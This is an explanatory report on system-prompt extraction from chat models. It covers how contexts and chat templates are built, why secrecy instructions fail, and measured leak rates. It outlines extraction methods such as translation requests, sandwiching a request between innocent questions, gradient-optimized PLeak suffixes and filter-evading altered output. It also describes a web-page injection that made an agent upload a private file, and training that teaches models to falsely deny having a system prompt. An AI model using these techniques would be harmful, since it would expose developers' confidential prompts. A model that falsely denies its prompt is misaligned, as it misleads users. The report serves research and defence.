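# Can chat models be made to reveal their system prompts and context formats?

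## What is in a chat model's context, and which parts are hidden from the user?

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, are large language models, programs that continue a text one piece at a time. A model stores nothing between replies, so for every reply the surrounding software sends it the whole conversation again, along with a lot of text that the user never typed. A model's context is all the text it receives before it writes the next piece.

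The best-known hidden part of the context is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places at the start to govern the model's behaviour. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) observe in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that companies often treat these prompts as secrets and that some marketplaces sell them. Users have tried to extract the prompts by sending messages that get the model to repeat hidden text in its replies. One Twitter user claimed to have obtained the prompt of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. People who make such claims rarely have the actual prompt to compare against, so it is hard to tell whether the model revealed its prompt or made one up.

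### How an application builds the context

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks that software has turned into numbers. A conversation appears on the screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as one continuous sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows this conversion in the documentation of a library for running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

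*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in some detail how the context is assembled for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The context begins with a short system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls. The tool descriptions come next. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, and its description gives its name, an explanation of what it does and a list of the values it needs. Codex has tools for running shell commands, keeping a plan and searching the web, plus any the user has connected. The main instructions, which are the system prompt in the usual sense, follow the tool descriptions.

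Before the user's message, Codex also adds a note on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, then any standing instructions the user has saved in files, then a note naming the current folder and the user's shell. An inserted notice is text of this kind, which an application adds to the context without showing it to the user. Codex can add more notices later. If the user moves to another folder, it appends a new notice and leaves the old one in place, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only if the new context begins with exactly the same tokens as the previous one. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects system prompts on his weblog, noted in April that a new version of Codex also injects prompts at the end of a turn when the user has set it a long-running goal.

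In Bolin's account, the notice about the current folder is labeled "user", although the user did not write it. The labels in a context rank its parts by authority, but they do not reliably show who wrote each part.

For an idea of the proportions, there is Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an animated walkthrough of a session in Claude Code, the company's own programming assistant. Its token counts are illustrative, not measurements. Before the user types anything, the context already holds 7,850 tokens:

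- 4,200 of system prompt
- 680 of saved memory, which are notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions
- 280 on the user's computer
- 570 of tool names and short descriptions of optional skills
- 2,120 from the user's own instruction files

The user's first request adds 45 tokens. By the time Claude has fixed the bug, the total is about 19,700. The terminal has shown about 2,200 of those tokens in full and another 9,400 or so only as one-line mentions, such as the name of a file Claude has read.

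Most of that undisplayed text is not secret, because the files, instruction files and saved memory belong to the user, who can open them at any time. The user cannot simply look up the rest, which is mainly the 4,200-token system prompt, plus the exact wording of some notices. Studies of extraction are about this smaller portion.

Text can also leave the context. In a long session, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction, and then reloads most of the material from the start of the session. Rules loaded only because Claude opened a certain file go into the summary with everything else, so their exact wording may no longer be in the context if a user asks for it later.

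### Roles, chat templates and special tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which has to mark where one message ends and the next begins. Developers label each message with a role. The roles are usually "system" for governing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies, often with "tool" for the results of tool calls. The application stores the conversation as a list of these labeled messages, and a chat template converts the list into the token sequence. The tags, special tokens and ordering that the template produces make up the context format. A special token is a reserved item in the model's vocabulary, such as an end-of-message marker, that ordinary typed text is not meant to produce.

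Formats differ from model to model, even when the models are built from the same base model. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and Zephyr-7B, which puts a role marker before each speaker's message. Such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template also has to open the assistant's message before the model starts writing. Otherwise the model, which only continues the sequence, may extend the user's message instead of answering it.

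OpenAI has published one such format in full: Harmony, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use. OpenAI's guide to the format includes a very short conversation in which a user asks for the sum of two and two and the model answers. The sequence is shown below piece by piece, with markers described in words and vocabulary numbers included for those that are special tokens.

| Piece, in order | Where it comes from | On the user's screen? |
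|---|---|---|
| Start-of-message marker (200006), then the role "user" | Chat template | No |
| Marker that ends the header and opens the content (200008) | Chat template | No |
| The question, "What is 2 + 2?" | User | Yes |
| End-of-message marker (200007) | Chat template | No |
| Start-of-message marker, then the role "assistant" | Chat template | No |
| Channel marker (200005), the channel name "analysis", content marker | Model | No |
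| A short note in which the model restates the task and plans its answer | Model | No |
| End-of-message marker, start-of-message marker, the role "assistant" | Model | No |
| Channel marker, the channel name "final", content marker | Model | No |
| The answer, "2 + 2 = 4." | Model | Yes |
| Marker for a finished reply (200002) | Model | No |

The user has seen two of the three messages in the sequence. The hidden one is in the "analysis" channel, where gpt-oss writes its chain of thought, the working notes that precede an answer. OpenAI also prints the model's output as 36 raw token numbers, of which eight make up the visible answer.

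The working notes are unusual among hidden text because the model writes them itself. Once the model has given a final answer, the application should drop the notes from later turns, unless they belong to a chain of tool calls that is still running. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the notes to end users, partly because they might reveal rules from the model's instructions. An app that displays raw working notes can therefore leak its system prompt even if no one asks for it.

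A real request would have two more messages before the question. In Harmony, the message with the role "system" holds the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date, how much effort to spend on reasoning and which channels exist. A separate message with the role "developer" holds what most people call the system prompt, along with descriptions of the developer's own tools. Developers usually write those descriptions in JSON, a common data format, and Harmony's software rewrites them as something like TypeScript type definitions. An extraction that copied them exactly from the context would therefore not match the developer's file.

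OpenAI designed Harmony to resemble the interface it offers to programmers, and the guide covers only gpt-oss, so Harmony should not be taken as a description of ChatGPT. Closed models may well use different markers. Whether a model can name its markers is a separate question from whether it can repeat its instructions.

### Consumer apps, bare API access and third-party apps

The amount of hidden text depends on how a person reaches the model, and the makers of consumer apps add the most. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The company publishes one version of the core text for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish. When Willison asked Claude about a passage he could not find in the published text, Claude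 replied that the core prompt is followed by blocks for memory, search, file creation and other features, depending on what the session has enabled. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's acknowledgment that some versions are unpublished.

These prompts can be very long. Those covered in a May 2026 Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul (RC Trust, 2026) run from about 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek news report from in.gr. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, obtained them by persuading the chatbots to disclose them. The word counts are therefore for the text he extracted, which may differ from the companies' actual prompts.

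Much of the length comes from tools. In May 2025 Breunig counted 16,739 words in an earlier Claude prompt that Johnson had extracted, against 2,218 in the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Nearly 80 percent of the Claude text concerned tools, and the description of the Google Drive search tool alone took up more than 1,700 words. That leaves roughly 3,400 words for everything else. Anthropic's published core prompts are about that size. Copes's *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* gives rough counts of 3,678 words for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and 3,227 for Claude Opus 5 in July, though only 1,706 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. So a published prompt of three thousand words does not contradict an extracted one of sixteen thousand, since the two may cover different parts of the context.

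Programmers can skip the app and send requests to the model through its API, an interface for other software. Anthropic's changes to its app prompts do not apply there. The programmer can write a system prompt or leave it out, in which case there may be no instructions to extract. Even then, the context may contain more than the question, since according to Bolin, OpenAI's server adds its own system message. The programmer also does not normally handle the context format. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* leaves the conversion into Harmony to the inference provider, the company that runs the model. With a closed model, a developer can know every word of the system prompt without knowing which markers surround it.

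People also build apps on other companies' models, mostly by writing a system prompt. Examples include custom GPTs, which people configure within ChatGPT and can offer in OpenAI's GPT Store, and the bots on Poe, a platform that hosts bots for many models. With these apps, it is often the builder who wants to keep the prompt hidden, since it may be most of the product. Poe lets builders choose whether to show their prompts. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 7,165 apps on the platform and found that 3,945 of them, or 55 percent, kept the prompt confidential, while the other 3,220 showed it to any visitor. The survey counts every app equally, however many users it has, so it measures builders' habits better than users' experience.

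### What the questioner has to work with

Zhang and colleagues put the questioner's position into a formula that fits all of these cases, at least roughly. A service holds a hidden prompt p. It accepts a query q, passes both to a language model LM, and returns

f_p(q) = LM(p, q).

The questioner chooses queries a₁, …, a_k and sees only the replies. From these the questioner makes a guess

g = reconstruct(f_p(a₁), …, f_p(a_k)),

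where "reconstruct" can be any way of working the replies into one text. The attempt succeeds to the extent that g contains p. Zhang and colleagues allow about a hundred queries and reset the service after each, which corresponds to opening a new chat every time. They give the questioner no access to the model's parameters, no knowledge of its design and no token likelihoods, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Hui and colleagues assume much the same, but write the model's input as p and q joined end to end.

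Joining the two strings leaves out the chat template, and both formulas treat p as one fixed text. For a modern app a closer description of the reply at turn t would be

r_t = LM(T(h_t, u₁, r₁, …, u_t)),

where u₁ to u_t are the user's messages, the earlier r's are the model's replies, h_t is all the hidden text present at that moment, and T is the template that puts everything in order and adds the markers. Written this way, the problem has two unknowns. One is h_t, which can have several authors and can change between one message and the next. The other is T, the format itself. Most experiments have gone after a fixed system prompt, so their results apply most directly to that part of h_t.

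People can also discover hidden text without talking to the model. For example, OpenAI keeps Codex's model-specific instructions in a public code repository, and the program assembles much of the context on the user's own machine. Other prompts appear in the code of web pages, and researchers can sometimes infer things about a server's contents from side channels such as its response times. This report doesn't count these methods as extraction, because they don't depend on the model repeating its context. Text from a public repository or a company's own website is still useful as ground truth, meaning the actual hidden text, known from a source other than the model's answers.

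## Why would a model repeat text it was told to keep secret?

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole context up to that point. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. If c is the context before the reply begins and y₁, …, y_n are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the reply is

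P(y₁, …, y_n | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(y_n | c, y₁, …, y_{n−1}).

The system prompt is part of c, including any sentence in it that tells the model to keep the prompt secret. Such a sentence can make the model less likely to reveal the prompt, because a model that has learned to follow instructions assigns lower probability to replies that violate them. But the sentence only shifts probabilities. The model can still repeat the prompt, since the text remains in the context and the vocabulary still includes every token needed to reproduce it.

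Telling a model to keep its prompt secret sometimes makes little difference. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, paired 212 system prompts with 44 extraction requests and randomly sampled 16 replies to each pair from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. At least one reply leaked the prompt in 47.2 percent of the pairs. When they added a sentence forbidding leaks to every prompt, the figure was 47.6 percent. The share of individual replies that leaked fell from 28.8 to 26.4 percent. They tried only one wording on one model, so other warnings may work better.

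The randomness also means that a model that refuses once may still leak the text on another attempt. If each reply has a probability L of leaking and a user asks m times in fresh chats, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − L)^m. If L is 5 percent, sixteen attempts give a 56 percent chance. In Dong and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, about half of the pairs that leaked did so only in the random replies, and not when the model always took its most probable token.

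### How a model copies earlier text

Chat models use a design called the transformer, in which the computation for each token draws on earlier tokens through a step called attention. For the current token the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and for each earlier token i a list called a key, kᵢ. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that token gets:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

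where d is the length of the lists. The model then mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. Many units called heads do this in parallel, in every layer of the network.

Suppose a hidden prompt begins "You are a cheerful cooking assistant", and the reply so far reads "You are a". Attention heads that specialize in copying can find where those words occurred earlier and pass on the word that followed, which makes "cheerful" a very probable next token. Once "cheerful" is in the reply, the same operation finds "cooking", and so on to the end of the prompt. A model needs this ability to quote a document or reuse a variable name in a program. The formula has no term for who wrote token i or whether it is confidential. These facts can matter only if training has made the queries and keys reflect them.

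In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of copying inside a model by measuring how strongly attention linked each output token to the prompt token just before the one it copied. In three cases where the prompt leaked exactly, a few attention heads showed clear links. In three failed attempts, the links were close to zero beyond the first two layers. This pattern is what copying by attention would produce, but six cases are very few, and a failed attempt contains no copy to link to, so some of the difference was inevitable.

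Liang and colleagues also found that prompts made of more predictable text leaked more often. Tool descriptions were an exception. The models sometimes reproduced long ones exactly, at lengths where exact copies of ordinary prose were very rare, even though the descriptions were written in JSON and full of web addresses and random keys, which should be hard to reproduce. Models can apparently copy text that makes little sense. This matters for consumer apps, where tool descriptions can make up most of the system prompt.

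### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have tried to train models to treat the parts of the context differently. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes a ranking in which system instructions outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

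GPT-3.5 Turbo learned this ranking of instructions from two kinds of artificial examples. In one kind, the instructions fit together. They were pieces of a single request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, placed at different levels, and the model learned to answer as if it had been given the whole request. In the other kind, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

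Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist prompt extraction required its own examples. Another model wrote requests for the system prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse them while still answering harmless questions about the prompt, such as whether the model had a browser. The refusals came from a model acting as if it could not see the system message. In one example, the user asks how the chat began, and the target answer falsely says that the user's own message was the first. A model trained this way may deny having a system prompt when it has one, so a denial is poor evidence about what the context contains.

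Wallace and colleagues report that the training improved resistance to extraction by 63 percent. It worked much better than a system message that explained the ranking. It also helped against attacks they had left out of the training data, including attempts to extract a password from the system prompt. However, the trained model also refused more of the harmless questions about its prompt.

The ranking is still a learned preference. A computer's processor enforces privileges, and a program cannot get past them with a persuasive request. A language model's ranking is stored in the same parameters that do the copying, and other text in the context can outweigh it if that text's influence is strong enough. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. They left changes to the architecture, such as marking each message's level in the model's internal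 representation of it, for later work. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, again through training.

Marking the boundary between the system prompt and the user's message is not enough either. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama-2 chat models all had such a boundary in their context formats, and Zhang and colleagues still extracted most of the prompts they tried. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) had an AI agent, steered by a researcher, try to get a secret code out of 363 models. It succeeded with 296. As they point out, each success shows only that the model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once.

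### Two ways the training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why some prompts could still get answers to harmful requests from models that had learned to refuse them. The study covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. It did not focus on system prompts, but its explanations apply to them fairly well, because keeping a prompt secret also depends on learned refusal.

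One reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and a message can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker can ask for a reply that begins with words of agreement. The request looks harmless, so the model complies. Each later token then depends partly on that opening, and in the training text, people who have just agreed to something rarely refuse it in the next sentence. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

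Extraction requests are especially hard to distinguish from ordinary ones because users often ask models to repeat, translate or summarize earlier text. A model should comply if that text is the user's own essay and refuse if it is the system prompt. The wording can be almost identical in both cases, so the model has to work out which text the user means before it can decide whether to refuse.

Their other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a huge and varied set of texts, but learns to refuse from a much smaller one. It can therefore understand requests in forms that the refusal training never covered, such as an unusual encoding, and answer them as if no rule applied. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a newer version of the problem, in which techniques that failed individually against a model succeeded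 when combined.

The audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues may contain an example of this. Of its 300 successes, 170 involved switching to a language other than English, most often French. Developers may have trained refusals mainly in English, which would explain the result. But the audit recorded only the first technique that worked on each model, so the count also depends on what the agent tried first. The explanation is also weaker for French, since chat models are likely to be familiar with it.

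Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. Making a model larger does not remove the conflict between its training objectives, and a more capable model understands more kinds of request that its refusal training may have missed. Developers can narrow this gap by covering more forms of request in training, as the results of Wallace and colleagues suggest, but they cannot list every form in advance.

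### Instructions, data and speakers

A more basic difficulty is that language models have no built-in distinction between text to obey and text to work on. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into something measurable. They treat a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, and let + mean joining two texts. The separation score is

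sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))],

where D measures how different two distributions of replies are, and E is the average over many examples. If a model ignores the difference between the inputs, moving x from one to the other changes nothing and the score is zero.

In practice, they put the task in the system message and the data in the user message, and added requests whose answers contain a word that shows the model has answered them. In one example, the task is to judge the mood of a business report, and the added request asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the request instead of treating it as part of the report. The practical score is the share of cases in which the word does not appear when the request is in the data, counting only cases in which it does appear when the request is among the instructions.

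The nine models scored from 13 to 73 percent, with GPT-4 at 21 and GPT-3.5 at 57. More careful prompting raised GPT-4's score to 95 percent, though GPT-4 had also helped write the test. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) raised the average for the seven open-weight models from 38 to 96 percent. But those models then answered the extra request less often even when it was a proper instruction, with the average falling from 68 to 50 percent. The test is somewhat harsh on chat models, since developers train them to do what users ask.

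Extraction involves the opposite confusion, in which the model treats the instructions in its system prompt as data that it can quote or translate. Zverev and colleagues did not measure this, so a high separation score would not by itself show that a model keeps its prompt secret.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that role labels are so weak because a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. To test this, they looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token in each layer. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the hidden states which tags surrounded a token. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

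They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's working notes an 85 percent probability of being working notes. Removing all the tags lowered this only to 83 percent, and wrapping the whole conversation in user tags brought it back to 85. In tests on four open-weight models, the probes still rated text written by users as user text, at 76 to 88 percent, when it was inside tool tags.

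The confusion also predicted how often attacks worked. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to trick an agent into uploading a private file by hiding a command in a web page. The attack worked 2 percent of the time when the command had the lowest probe scores for resembling user text, and 70 percent of the time when it had the highest. They conclude that models resist familiar attacks mostly by recognizing them, without keeping track of who is speaking. Wallace and colleagues had interpreted their own results more hopefully, as a sign that the model had absorbed the ranking. The two findings are compatible if the training works against some new kinds of attack but fails when an attacker keeps adapting.

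If Ye and colleagues are right, a user who writes like a developer may gain some of a developer's authority. They also found that the probe rated text as less like a system prompt the later it appeared in the context, and that adding real system tags made no difference. A secrecy rule near the end of a very long prompt might therefore carry less weight than one at the start. They did not test either possibility directly or try to extract system prompts, and they probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

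Role confusion is also not necessary for a leak. In Dong and colleagues' collection, the request that worked most often was a plain one from the user, not disguised as coming from anyone else. A model could identify the speaker correctly and still comply, and competing objectives explain that case better.

### Can a leak be seen before it happens?

Dong and colleagues also used a probe to find out whether a model's hidden states show that it is about to leak. They probed Llama-3.1-8B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. They also tested GPT-4o but could not probe it because its hidden states are not public. They counted a reply as a leak if it overlapped heavily with the system prompt or if another model recognized it as the prompt in another form, such as a translation. This method misclassified eight of the 500 replies that they labeled by hand.

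The probe takes a list of numbers h, derived from the hidden states at the last token before the reply begins, and computes

ŷ = σ(W · h + b),

where W and b are learned from examples and σ squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. The output ŷ estimates the risk that at least one reply will leak. Dong and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaking case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5. On combinations of system prompts and requests that were both absent from the training data, the probes scored 0.94 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.93 for Llama and 0.90 for the larger Qwen. Probes with random weights stayed near 0.5.

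These are good scores for such a simple method, but the hardest test contained only eight new requests, all from the same published collection as the rest. The study also mostly left out computer-optimized requests and attempts spread over several messages.

Dong and colleagues say the probe detects an "intent" to leak, which they define as a hidden yes-or-no variable that drives the behaviour. The evidence shows only that information about the coming leak is present and easy to read. A model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden states at the position the probe reads, so those states must already contain some information about whether the reply will open with a refusal or with compliance. The probe may be detecting little more than that. To show that the detected pattern causes the leak, researchers would need to change it and see whether the reply changes too. Dong and colleagues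 write that they are far from explaining the mechanism.

### Do abler models leak more?

More capable models might leak more, since leaking requires both copying text and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing the share of prompts they could extract from each of eleven models with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was positive but weak (r = 0.28), with exam scores accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in leakage. With only eleven models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be positive or negative.

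Comparisons between particular models are more informative. The two studies used different prompts, requests and definitions of a leak, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Models, from less to more able | Prompts or pairs leaked (percent) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B, 13B, 70B | 91.2, 93.7, 95.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, 13B | 84.4, 93.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
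| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 89.4, 83.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, GPT-4o | 66.4, 47.2, 46.2, 37.1 | Dong and colleagues |

In the Llama-2 and Vicuna families, the larger models leaked more. Liang and colleagues found the same with Pythia, a series of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the Pythia models differ only in size and have no special training in following instructions, they are probably the cleanest evidence that size by itself makes copying easier. In the newer group, the more capable models leaked less, but the two Qwen models leaked almost equally, even though one is more than four times as large as the other. Most of the decline comes from differences between developers, whose training methods also differ.

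A more capable model is better at reproducing its context, but also better at learning when to refuse. Whether it reveals its prompt therefore probably depends on how much its developer has trained it to protect the prompt. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the four models Dong and colleagues tested, but one type of request extracted 117 of the 212 prompts from it. This request hid the extraction among several small tasks and left the model to work out which one to carry out. The same request extracted only 6, 7 and 25 prompts from the other three models, which Dong and colleagues attribute to those models being worse at following instructions.

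## How often does extraction succeed when the true text is known?

To measure how often extraction succeeds, researchers need to know the hidden prompt already, so most of them supply it themselves. They give a model the prompt, send requests as an outsider would, and compare the replies with the original.

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro ran an early test on GPT-3 in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), using requests they wrote by hand. Applications built on GPT-3 joined the hidden prompt and the user's text into one string, so the model had no marker to tell them apart.

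Hui and colleagues later tried the same requests on five open-weight models, with five sets of prompts. In four of the 25 combinations, the replies contained the complete prompt more than half the time. In 17 others, they did so less than 10 percent of the time. Two of the models, GPT-J and OPT, had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably explains some of the low success rates. All four of the better results came from the other three models. The requests therefore transferred poorly to other models, but the retest is weak evidence of how well they had worked on GPT-3.

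### Eleven models and 853 prompts

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took 853 prompts from three public sources and used each one as a hidden prompt:

- 500 task instructions that a language model had written
- 200 opening messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, leaving out very long ones
- 153 descriptions of roles for ChatGPT to play, such as a food critic, which come closest to the system prompts of real apps

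They wrote five extraction requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, for a total of 105 per prompt. The five originals alone had extracted most of the prompts in a separate development set. A full attack on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt, but there were hundreds of prompts, so they sent GPT-4 only the 15 requests that had worked best during development.

An outsider who receives 105 replies doesn't know which is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another model pick the most credible reply, based on its agreement with the others, and scored only that one. This is stricter than counting a success whenever any of the 105 replies matches.

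They scored each guess g against the hidden prompt p in two ways:

exact(p, g) = 1 if every sentence of p appears word for word in g, and 0 otherwise

approx(p, g) = 1 if |LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9, and 0 otherwise

LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The vertical bars mean length in tokens.

Suppose a railway company's prompt reads: "You help customers plan rail journeys. Answer politely and very briefly. Never offer refunds. The staff discount code is MAPLE." If each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count, the prompt has 20 tokens. A guess that omits only the final word shares 19 of them in order, or 95 percent, so it passes the approximate score. It fails the exact score because the last sentence is incomplete. A guess that includes the code but has "customer" instead of "customers"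 gets the same two results. Missing the only secret in the prompt therefore scores the same as missing a single letter.

Neither score penalizes additions, either. If a guess contains the whole prompt followed by three rules that the model made up, it passes both.

Here are the results for six of the eleven models, averaged over the three sets of prompts.

| Model | Every sentence exact (percent) | At least 90 percent of tokens in order (percent) |
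|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| Vicuna 1.3 13B | 74.1 | 93.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42.5 | 94.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 48.7 | 67.9 |

(The text of the paper also gives 83.5 percent for GPT-4, the figure in the earlier comparison of abler and less able models, and doesn't explain the difference.)

The models rank differently depending on which score is used. The newer 13-billion-parameter Vicuna had the lowest exact score of all eleven models but one of the highest approximate scores. Some of this gap comes from trivial differences, since a changed capital letter or an extra space is enough to fail the exact test. The approximate score is therefore probably the better measure of how much of a prompt leaked, unless a single word in the prompt matters much more than the others.

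It becomes less informative as prompts get longer. A tenth of a 20-word prompt is two words, but a tenth of the 16,739-word Claude prompt that Breunig counted is more than 1,600 words, enough for a tool's complete description.

The prompts in this test also contained no request for secrecy. Only general training could have discouraged the models from revealing them, so the rates are not estimates for a product whose developer has tried to protect the prompt.

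Zhang and colleagues also tried extraction on some commercial services. They could check the result for one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic had published a version of Claude 3's system prompt dated 4 March 2024. They asked the model to give its prompt in other languages and translated the replies back into English. The result, dated 13 March, was close to the published text but had one extra sentence and lacked three others. The differences were the same in every language they tried, so they think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in between. If so, the extracted text was more current than the published prompt, which is reliable ground truth only for the period when it was in use.

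### Computer-optimized requests

The requests in these early tests were either handwritten or GPT-4's paraphrases of handwritten ones. Hui and colleagues instead had a computer search for better ones. Their method, PLeak, needs an open-weight model to practise on and a small set of sample prompts. It starts from a short string of random tokens, q, and keeps changing tokens in it to make

P(p | p + q)

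as high as possible across the sample prompts p. In words, it looks for the string that, placed after a prompt, makes the model most likely to output that prompt. The model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect this probability, narrow down which tokens are worth trying.

Searching for a string that recovers whole prompts at once tends to get stuck, so PLeak starts with only the first few dozen tokens of each sample prompt and adds more in steps. The opening matters most because a model that has reproduced the beginning of a text can easily copy the rest. The search took about two hours on one high-end graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters. The questioner then sends several of the strings to the target model and keeps the text the replies share.

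Hui and colleagues used four measures of success. An exact match requires the reconstructed prompt to equal the true one, apart from punctuation. A substring match also allows extra text around the true prompt. The other two give partial credit, one for how few edits would turn the reconstructed prompt into the true one and one for similarity of meaning.

The first two measures can give very different results. On one set of very short prompts, Perez and Ribeiro's requests got the Falcon model to include the whole prompt in 87.9 percent of its replies, but none of the replies matched the prompt exactly, apparently because the model always added something. Someone reading such a reply would have the whole prompt but, without the true text to compare it with, might not be able to tell where it ended.

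PLeak averaged 82 percent exact matches over the 25 combinations of model and prompt set, ranging from 33 to 100 percent. Its substring rate was above 90 percent in 15 of them. The conditions favoured the attack, since the practice model had the same design as the target.

Hui and colleagues then tested their requests on 50 real Poe apps whose builders had left the prompt visible. This was harder in one way, because the researchers had optimized the requests on Llama-2 and the apps ran on various models. The prompts were still short, averaging 97 tokens.

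| Requests | Exact match (percent) | Substring match (percent) | Mean similarity of meaning (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, 2022 | 2 | 16 | 0.753 |
| Handwritten, 2023 | 20 | 24 | 0.772 |
| PLeak, one request | 42 | 60 | 0.929 |
| PLeak, four requests | 68 | 72 | 0.972 |

The 68 percent is 34 of 50 apps, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 79 percent. Even the lower end is well above the result for the handwritten requests.

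However, the optimization may not account for most of this success. On Poe, PLeak also asked for the reply in a slightly altered form, in case a filter was blocking copies of the prompt, and the researchers reversed the change afterwards. They estimate that this raised the substring rate by about 50 percentage points. Without it, PLeak would have scored about 20 percent, much like the handwritten requests of 2023. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to add the same instruction to the handwritten requests.

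Builders who publish their prompts may also differ from those who hide them. Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on an app of their own, and it did equally well whether the prompt was visible or hidden. This suggests that Poe's privacy setting by itself gives no protection. But a builder who wants secrecy may also add a rule against disclosure to the prompt, which a builder who publishes the prompt has little reason to do.

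### When similar meaning counts as success

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer models and counted success more loosely. They converted the hidden prompt and the reply into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and computed the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Anything from 0.9 upward counted as a successful extraction. They chose 0.9 because most of Hui and colleagues' results had exceeded it, so the threshold reflects what earlier attacks had achieved. They did not derive it from how much of a prompt a thief would need.

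The tests used three kinds of handwritten request. One gives the model step-by-step instructions, another shows it examples of the desired reply, and the third places the request between two innocent questions. Without any defence, the third kind had success rates of 98.5, 87 and 99.2 percent against GPT-4 on three sets of prompts. GPT-4.1, a later model, leaked less in most of the tests. The highest success rates against it on the same sets were 67.5, 80 and 40.9 percent.

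The results also depended heavily on the request. On the set with the longest prompts, GPT-4 leaked 45.5 percent of them in response to step-by-step instructions and 87 percent when the request was placed between innocent questions. Any measured rate is therefore only a lower limit on what a more inventive questioner could achieve.

Similarity of meaning is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to copy an app's behaviour, because a good paraphrase might be enough. It is a poor measure for secrets, because removing one word out of twenty in the railway example would probably change the embedding very little.

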